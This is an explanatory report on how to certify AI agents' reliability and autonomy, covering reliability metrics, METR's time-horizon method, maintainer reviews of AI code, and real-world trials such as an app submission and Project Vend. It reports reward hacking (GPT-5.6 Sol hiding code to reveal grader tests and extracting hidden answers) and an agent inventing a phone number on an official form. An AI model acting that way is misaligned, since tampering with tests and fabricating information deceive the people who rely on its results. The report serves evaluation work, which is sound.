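| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and field names change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when testers reword the request |
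| Predictability | Calibration | Whether work done with 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it breaks one |

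To measure outcome consistency, testers find the success rate *p* for each task and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Over many runs, an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would score about 0.64, while an agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest would score 1.

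Predictability as a whole is just the Brier score, while consistency and robustness are averages of their parts, with the two action measures sharing one part. Overall reliability is then

*R* = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because the worst failures are rare. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time would get a high average. They recommend treating safety as a separate, hard requirement. Their safety score is

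*S* = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. This formula has a milder version of the same fault. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a trivial violation in 4%. A certifier should ask for the counts at each level of severity.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

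Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. They planned to run each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded requests with typos and abbreviations, made 20% of tool calls fail, renamed data fields, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. An AI model judged whether the agents had broken rules.

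Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, lists the results. Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The τ-bench figures below come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

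| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Reliability | Tasks without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.70 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.81 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.89 | 93.6% |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled from the first model to the last, while outcome consistency barely changed. Much of Claude 3 Haiku's consistency comes from failing the same tasks every time.

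The sample is small, however. These percentages fit three runs on each of the 26 tasks, or 78 in total, rather than the five per task that the paper describes. If so, GPT-5.5 gave mixed results on five tasks and GPT-5.2 on six, so a single task accounts for the difference in outcome consistency. The figures also imply a correlation of about 0.6 between repeats of the same task. GPT-5.5's 78 runs are therefore equivalent to about 35 independent ones, and its 79.5% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way as an estimate for similar airline tasks. The correlation between different tasks in one family should be lower than 0.6, so 0.3 is plausible, but only a guess.

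A model can be much less consistent on one kind of task than on another. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. A certifier who tested only the airline requests in τ-bench would not have seen the lower consistency on GAIA.

The GAIA results also show why a claim that an agent is fit for a task needs its success rate as well as its reliability score. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy has a reliability of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for GPT-5.5, which has 62.8% accuracy. The less accurate agent scores higher because it behaves more consistently from run to run, with a consistency of 0.80 compared with 0.61. Its low accuracy would still make it unsuitable for placing orders.

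On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. Rewording the request reduced accuracy more, and the agents kept between 66% and 100% of it. Employees who write to the purchasing agent won't all use the testers' wording, so testers should include hurried, misspelt requests in the sample.

The agents' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The most accurate agent on GAIA, at 79.2%, had a discrimination score of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. If the purchasing agent were similar, it couldn't be trusted to hand difficult orders to a buyer, because it would be almost as confident about the orders it got wrong as about those it got right.

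GPT-5.5's safety score on τ-bench was 0.96, even though it broke a rule in about one task in 16. Including safety in the average would have raised its reliability score from 0.89 to 0.90. The most common violation across the models was a wrong charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly in two years of rapid progress. They used one harness per benchmark, and a different harness might have changed the results. They also had to correct their outcome-consistency formula after four outside readers noticed that it gave zero to every task with mixed results. The choice of measures and weights is partly subjective, so the finding that reliability rose less than accuracy is weaker than it sounds. The two are also measured on different scales, so a move from 0.8 to 0.9 may be harder on one than on the other.

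High enough accuracy might also make the other measures unnecessary. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in principle, but put the accuracy needed for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Even if they are wrong about the agents, showing accuracy in that range would take between 2,995 and about 300,000 independent runs without a failure.

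### The purchasing agent's two thresholds

In its simulated test, version 3.2 of the purchasing agent completed 1,984 of 2,000 requests correctly, or 99.2%. With 16 failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1.2%, so the lower limit on its success rate is about 98.8%, which is too low to support the 99% claim even for the simulator. At the same failure rate, testers would need nearly 7,000 requests to raise the lower limit to 99%. If none of the 2,000 orders was harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful orders would be 0.15%, which is also too high.

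A new test could use 2,995 requests for both thresholds. The agent would pass if it placed no harmful orders and got no more than 20 wrong. Testers could check the success threshold with 299 requests and require every one to be right, but this would be unfair to a good agent. An agent that truly gets 99.5% of orders right has a 22% chance of passing that shorter test, and about a 92% chance of making no more than 20 mistakes in 2,995. The harm threshold is still strict, because an agent that does harm once in 10,000 orders, a tenth of the rate the claim allows, would fail about a quarter of the time.

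The claim's narrow wording saves the developer a lot of work. Because the claim is limited to 140 suppliers and last year's mix of requests, testers can sample at random from the company's records of about 20,800 requests a year. Problems with one supplier will appear in the sample in roughly their true proportion, and testers don't need to correct for families. If the claim covered any supplier, they would have to sample suppliers too.

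But the agent's memory lasts a week, so it links orders together. If the agent saves a fraudster's bank details on Monday, it may pay the fraudster again on Thursday. Suppose the correlation between harmful orders in the same week is only 0.01. With 400 orders a week, the design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.01, or about 5, so harmful orders tend to come in batches of about five. Testers would need about 14,900 orders, which would take 37 weeks to collect, but the claim lapses after 26 weeks.

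The developer could shorten the test by resetting the memory every day. With 80 orders a day and the same correlation, the design effect falls to 1.79, and testers need about 5,400 orders, or just over 13 weeks' worth. The claim would then have to specify daily resets, and the agent would lose anything useful it learns during the week.

### When the sample costs too much

For the purchasing agent, the runs themselves are affordable. At $2 of computing per order, 2,995 runs cost about $6,000. Checking the results costs more, since a buyer who spends ten minutes confirming each one will need about 500 hours. Developers may therefore still object that they can't afford samples this large.

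For a general claim, the objection is much stronger. Testers would need 299 task families, each with its own environment and grader. If each family took an engineer two weeks to build, all 299 would take more than 11 years of work. Very low failure rates are also impractical to demonstrate through testing. Demonstrating aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without such an error, and driverless cars face a similar problem with the number of miles required. Aviation certifiers also rely on other evidence, such as how a manufacturer developed and checked the software.

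Stratified sampling slightly reduces the number of runs needed. Testers divide orders into groups, test some groups more heavily, and weight the results by each group's share of real orders. Suppose again that the agent correctly handles 99.5% of orders from familiar suppliers and 90% of orders from new suppliers, which make up 2% of all orders. By testing orders from new suppliers more heavily, testers could measure the agent's overall success rate with about 18% fewer runs. They would also avoid drawing conclusions about new suppliers from a handful of orders.

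Stratification does not by itself lower the zero-failure bound, because the orders that testers skip might be the harmful ones. It helps a lot if something other than testing makes one group safe. Suppose the purchasing system itself blocks every order that could do harm, except among the 5% of orders that involve a new address or bank account. Up to 2% of the orders in that group could then cause harm without breaking the overall limit of 0.1%, and testers would need 149 clean runs from the group to show that the rate is below 2%. They would also have to test the block separately.

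Limiting the damage each failure can do can reduce the number of runs needed. If the company lowers the agent's spending limit from $5,000 to $1,000, it can tolerate five times as many harmful orders for the same total loss. Testers then need to show a rate below 0.5%, which takes 598 clean runs instead of 2,995. However, buyers have to approve more orders. The spending limit also doesn't prevent leaked data or broken laws, so those harms still need the stricter test.

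Prior evidence can also count towards the total. Suppose version 3.1 completed 4,000 orders without harm, and testers treat each as worth a quarter of an order by version 3.2. They could credit the new version with 1,000 clean runs and do about 2,000 more. The weight is a judgement, and a developer who wants to finish testing sooner will prefer a higher one. A better model may also fail in new ways. The certifier should therefore set the weight before the new test begins and publish the limit that the new runs support alone, which is 0.15% for 2,000 clean runs.

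## Measuring how long an agent can work alone

The purchasing agent's orders are short jobs that would take a buyer about ten minutes each. A developer claiming general autonomy also has to show that its agent can finish long jobs, where an early mistake can ruin hours of later work. The figure it is most likely to quote is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time.

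The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for 16 hours, a common misreading that one of the paper's main authors corrected in a January note from METR (2026). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new results, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

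A developer can't reach a long time horizon by adding up short tasks. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. The purchasing agent's 400 orders a week would take a buyer about 67 hours, but each order still counts as a ten-minute task.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's method has five steps.

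1. METR assembles tasks of very different lengths. The current suite has 228, from about 80 families, and they take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and software can grade them all.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses estimates.
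3. The agent makes about six independent runs at each task, and each run passes or fails. METR first chooses and adjusts the harness on a separate, smaller set of tasks, and afterwards its staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

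In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) sets out the curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length. If *t* is the time a person needs, the agent's predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, so twenty similar tasks together count as about four and a half.

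An agent with a 50% success rate overall may be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### A worked curve for Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results. Take the model's horizon as 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours, at 80%. Then *h* is 16, and the 80% figure fixes the slope:

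(3.1 / 16)^β = 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, so β = ln 0.25 / ln(3.1 / 16) ≈ 0.845

Rearranging the curve gives the task length for any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For 99%, that is 16 × (1/99)^(1/0.845), or about 0.07 hours, which is roughly four minutes.

| Success rate | Task length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | METR's estimate |
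| 90% | 1 hour 11 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 95% | 29 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | 4 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99.9% | 16 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

The drop from 16 hours to four minutes is a useful warning to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but the four-minute figure is extrapolated beyond the data and should not appear in a certificate. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

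The 16-hour figure is also uncertain. METR reported it as "at least 16 hours" because its task suite can't reliably measure anything longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing the news site The Decoder, gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If the 80% horizon stayed at 3.1 hours, a 50% horizon of 8.5 hours would put the 99% horizon at 18 minutes, and one of 55 hours would put it at 14 seconds. The longer 50% horizon gives the shorter 99% horizon because the curve has to be flatter to pass through both points. In practice the 50% and 80% estimates would move together, so the range from 14 seconds to 18 minutes isn't a proper confidence interval, but it shows that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent can work reliably.

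Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve as well. METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, so judging by that number alone would rank this hypothetical agent below the real one, even though it was strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

Human time is also least informative about difficulty in the range where the 99% figure falls. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the AI systems, so a four-minute task and a twenty-minute task may be about equally hard for an agent. If the purchasing agent's developer wants to claim 99% success on ten-minute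 orders, it should measure the failure rate on ten-minute orders directly.

### Few long tasks, and few measured times

Testers can find an agent's limit only if they include tasks that it fails. According to Metavert, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR says that none takes more than 30 hours. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Because the model failed so few of the longest tasks, METR could tell that it was better than earlier models, but not by how much.

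The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) released the current suite in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. METR later calculated that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours or 64.

These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest listed times probably include many whose times METR overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to correct for this and estimated that those models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, but it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

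On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected its own calculation by removing a penalty on steep slopes, a common technique called regularisation, which had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The confidence intervals are so wide that this hardly changes what anyone can conclude about a single model, but a developer who had advertised a horizon of ten hours might have had to change it to eight, even though the agent had not changed.

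The choice of tasks affects the measured horizon more than the correction did. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 when METR moved to the new suite. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks a few optimisation tasks that suited the model explain most of the difference. A developer could also deliberately tune a model to the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in the original data only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 scored, and that anyone could look up their topics.

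METR has since been adding harder tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks can raise the upper limit of the measurement, but estimated human times will remain a weak point wherever nobody has been timed doing the work.

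### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different horizons from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the grader's tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

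| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The estimated time horizon can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. Suppose an agent makes 20 runs at tasks of one length, solves 8 honestly, cheats in 6 and fails 6. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 57% if they leave those runs out and 70% if they count them as successes. The 50% horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two. When much of the cheating happens on the longest tasks, of which the suite has few, the choice of rule can move the estimate by hundreds of hours.

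METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be false. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and the result is far outside the range the suite can measure. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

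The standard method of counting cheating as failure is right for supporting a claim that an agent can do the work alone, since a customer who orders packing tape gains nothing if the agent alters the order record instead of filling the order. But 11.3 hours is not a safe figure for ruling out a dangerous ability, because the model may be able to do the tasks it cheated on. Testers would do better to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks. They should also report the cheating separately, because an agent that tampers with its tests may also tamper with records its owner relies on.

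METR disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Whether people would accept the work

Even without cheating, an agent can pass automatic tests with work that its users wouldn't accept. METR has studied this problem twice, using changes to open-source software. Programmers submit such a change as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code.

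For its first study, METR (2025) gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff, not the maintainers, then reviewed one run from each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 runs had passed all the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken.

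Four passing submissions are too few to estimate a general rate, and METR's staff may have been stricter or more lenient than the people who run the projects. The second study (METR, 2026) addressed both problems by having four active maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each pull request. 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents ran on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

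The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. The models scored about 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader before this adjustment, and about 24 points lower after it. METR concludes that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes.

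Some rejections were only about style, but others were for code that broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Human developers can usually revise their code after feedback, but the agents had no chance to, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of producing acceptable code. The first submission is still the relevant one for an agent that works unattended, because nobody is there to send it back. The rejection rate may well be lower for newer models. METR found only weak evidence on whether the gap was growing, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR compared only the models that had been the best at their release.

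A modest rejection rate would change the horizons a great deal. Suppose reviewers rejected one in five of Claude Mythos Preview's passing solutions, whatever the task length. For half of its work to be acceptable, 62.5% would have to pass the automatic grader. The curve reaches that pass rate at about 8.7 hours, which would replace 16 hours as the 50% horizon. There would be no 80% horizon, because even an agent that passed every test would have only 80% of its work accepted. The one-in-five rate is hypothetical, but a certifier could measure the real rate by having experienced people review a random sample of passing runs.

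METR's November update covers work that is harder to grade automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on tasks with clear answers is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do on tasks that need judgement, such as deciding which of two struggling suppliers is more likely to survive the year.

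### The case for the measure, and the case against

Despite these problems, the time horizon can compare models whose abilities are too far apart for an ordinary benchmark. Once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, researchers have to replace it, and the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that measuring tasks by how long they take people puts tests of very different difficulty on one scale, so GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, fits on the same chart as models that write complex programs. METR's January estimates show the 50% horizon doubling about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Noise in the estimates for individual models matters less here because the trend covers several years and a very wide range of task lengths.

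A human reference such as "tasks that take a programmer three hours" also gives a manager some idea of the work involved, which "74% on a benchmark" does not. But METR's programmers came to each task without background knowledge. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who knew the project might finish a "three-hour" task much sooner.

Most of the evidence comes from software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential growth in those fields but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a 16-hour horizon on software tasks can't be converted into a horizon for purchasing tasks.

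The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the original paper's list of ways they differ from real work: software can grade every task, the agent never has to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. But that isn't a reason to ignore the results, because an agent that can't finish a tidy task is unlikely to manage an untidy version of it. The METR employee's post adds that agents have produced web browsers and other well-specified programs that would take people weeks or months, so a horizon can also understate what agents can do when the goal is clear.

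Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and finds much shorter horizons there. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The comparison casts doubt on any forecast that assumes agents will have the same horizon at work as on METR's task suite. It can't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the companies' tasks and methods differ from METR's.

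### Which claims a horizon supports

A time horizon is mainly evidence for a capability claim, that an agent can do certain work alone. Such a claim should include the task length, success rate, kind of task, harness and confidence interval. Other testers could check a claim that an agent "completes half of self-contained software tasks that take a professional about five hours."

A time horizon can't support a ceiling claim, that an agent acts alone up to a stated level and no further, because it doesn't measure permissions. An agent with a five-minute horizon could still place an unapproved order for $5,001. A horizon of "at least 16 hours" also doesn't set an upper limit on what a model can do. When METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend instead of the horizon.

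A success rate of 50% or 80% is, for most purposes, far too low to support a fitness claim, which is the claim that an owner can safely leave the agent unsupervised. The curve also counts only passes and failures, not harm. A horizon can still help to refute a fitness claim if the tasks resemble the work. The purchasing agent's developer could time buyers on routine reorders (say, ten minutes), comparisons of three quotations (two hours) and renegotiations of annual contracts (three days), then fit a curve to the agent's results on the same tasks. If the agent's success rate fell to 80% at two hours, the company would know not to give it the contract renegotiations. The company would still have to count the failures and harmful orders among the ten-minute reorders.

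## Trials on real work

The most direct way to count those failures is to give the agent real orders. Employees write the requests, suppliers answer them, and the company pays for the mistakes. Employees will make some requests that no tester thought of. They may also joke with the agent, try to exploit it or stop using it.

Trials with real consequences are more informative but harder to run. Evaluators can't undo an agent's dealings with a supplier and try again, and a mistake can hurt people who never agreed to take part. So evaluators have to restrict the agent's actions and set the conditions for stopping the trial before it begins.

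### Three stages of exposure

A company can start with almost no exposure and increase it as evidence accumulates.

In the first stage, the agent proposes orders while buyers do the purchasing as before. Evaluators measure the share of proposals that are correct. A second buyer should judge the agent's order and the first buyer's without knowing which is which. Agreement between the two orders is a poor measure, because the first buyer may be wrong or two suppliers may be equally good. The company stops the trial if wrong proposals exceed a limit it chose beforehand, or if any proposal would have done serious harm. Mistakes do very little harm at this stage, but evaluators can't see what the agent does when a supplier rejects its order or delivers late.

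In the second stage, the agent places each order once a buyer approves it. Evaluators count the proposals that buyers reject or change and the errors that buyers miss. The trial goes back to the first stage if the agent makes too many errors, or if buyers miss so many that their approval no longer protects the company.

In the third stage, the agent acts alone within limits that other software enforces, such as a spending cap. Evaluators count the orders it gets right without help, the harmful orders and the interventions. They pause the trial after any harmful order and end it once the agent has made too many mistakes to meet its target.

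### Open-world evaluations

Researchers have begun to test agents on real work, mostly to find out what is possible. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) names this approach "open-world evaluation". Such an evaluation typically gives an agent one or a few long tasks, which would take a person days or weeks, in a setting with live users or services. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The evaluators then study the agent's logs in detail instead of calculating an average score. Evaluations can have these features to different degrees, and some in the paper took place in a closed test environment.

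The case for trials on real work is that benchmarks can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Developers can train for any task that is precise enough to grade automatically, which inflates scores. An agent may also fail a benchmark task it could otherwise have done because a website requires proof that the user is human. With a single task, evaluators can deal with that obstacle by hand and spend far more money on the attempt.

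Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations. Evaluators should:

- state which ability they are measuring and what a success would imply;
- record when, why and how people intervened;
- analyse the logs and publish them;
- monitor the agent while it works;
- do practice runs first;
- report the cost.

Anthropic's agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, for about $20,000. Some people admired how long the agents had worked productively, while others complained that the compiler fell short of professional standards. The two groups were judging different abilities, and specifying which one was being tested would have prevented the argument.

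### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues based these recommendations partly on their own trial, the first in the CRUX project. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to see whether the agent could handle certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had its own virtual Mac and email account, and it knew it was being evaluated.

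The agent first did two practice runs, which stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. It then built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check without being prompted, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Setting up the trial had taken another eight hours of human work and $50.

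People intervened five times. The researchers attribute four interventions to Apple's rules or a crash in the harness, and one to the agent, which couldn't find login details they had already given it. Separating the causes is right for judging what the agent can do, but an owner who wants to leave an agent unattended has to count all five, because a harness crash also stops the work.

The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers, who checked on the agent once a day, discovered this only when they studied the logs. This was one reason they recommended closer monitoring while an agent works. The finished app also had a sound switch that did nothing, but anyone who looked only at the outcome would have recorded a complete success.

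One trial can show that an agent is able to get an app published and that it can invent information on an official form, but it gives very little information about how often either would happen. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would still succeed in one trial out of 20, so one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, with 95% confidence. Kapoor and colleagues say that such trials can't cleanly rank models, and they present the result as an early warning. They told Apple four weeks before publication because spammers might soon submit apps in the same way.

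### Two research papers that their judges rejected

Unlike publishing an app, research has no clear finish, so an agent has to decide for itself when its work is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so it could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

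For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and internet access. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence and unclear writing. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

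The logs help explain the failures. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When a separate AI reviewer repeatedly rejected its drafts, the agent added caveats and narrowed its claims instead of starting again. The agent finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent.

The researchers asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median forecast gave the agent a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agent to get stuck on technical errors. Testing only its engineering would have led to an overestimate of its ability as a researcher.

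The researchers intervened three times, to repair a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The last two interventions gave the agent extra chances, which makes the rejections more convincing. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. To check whether the harness had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same failures. Two questions are a small sample of research, and the team plans to test newer models on more papers.

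### Three attempts at running a shop

Anthropic's Project Vend is the trial most similar to the purchasing agent's work. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had published a test in which models run a simulated vending business. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a real one in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic's employees.

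The first phase, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Customers also talked it into discounts. It agreed to end them but brought them back within days. Even this trial was partly simulated, since the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it.

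Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, when the agent ran on newer models with better tools and instructions and the business grew to three cities. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a rule requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. But the company changed the models, tools and instructions together, and employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed.

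People also still checked every purchase, because the agent could not pay for anything itself. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions, but this was a poor substitute for human approval. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. They were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Wall Street Journal reporters who took over as customers persuaded the agent to give away all its products, according to Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues' essay *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*.

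The third phase the essay describes is a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, including one for candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

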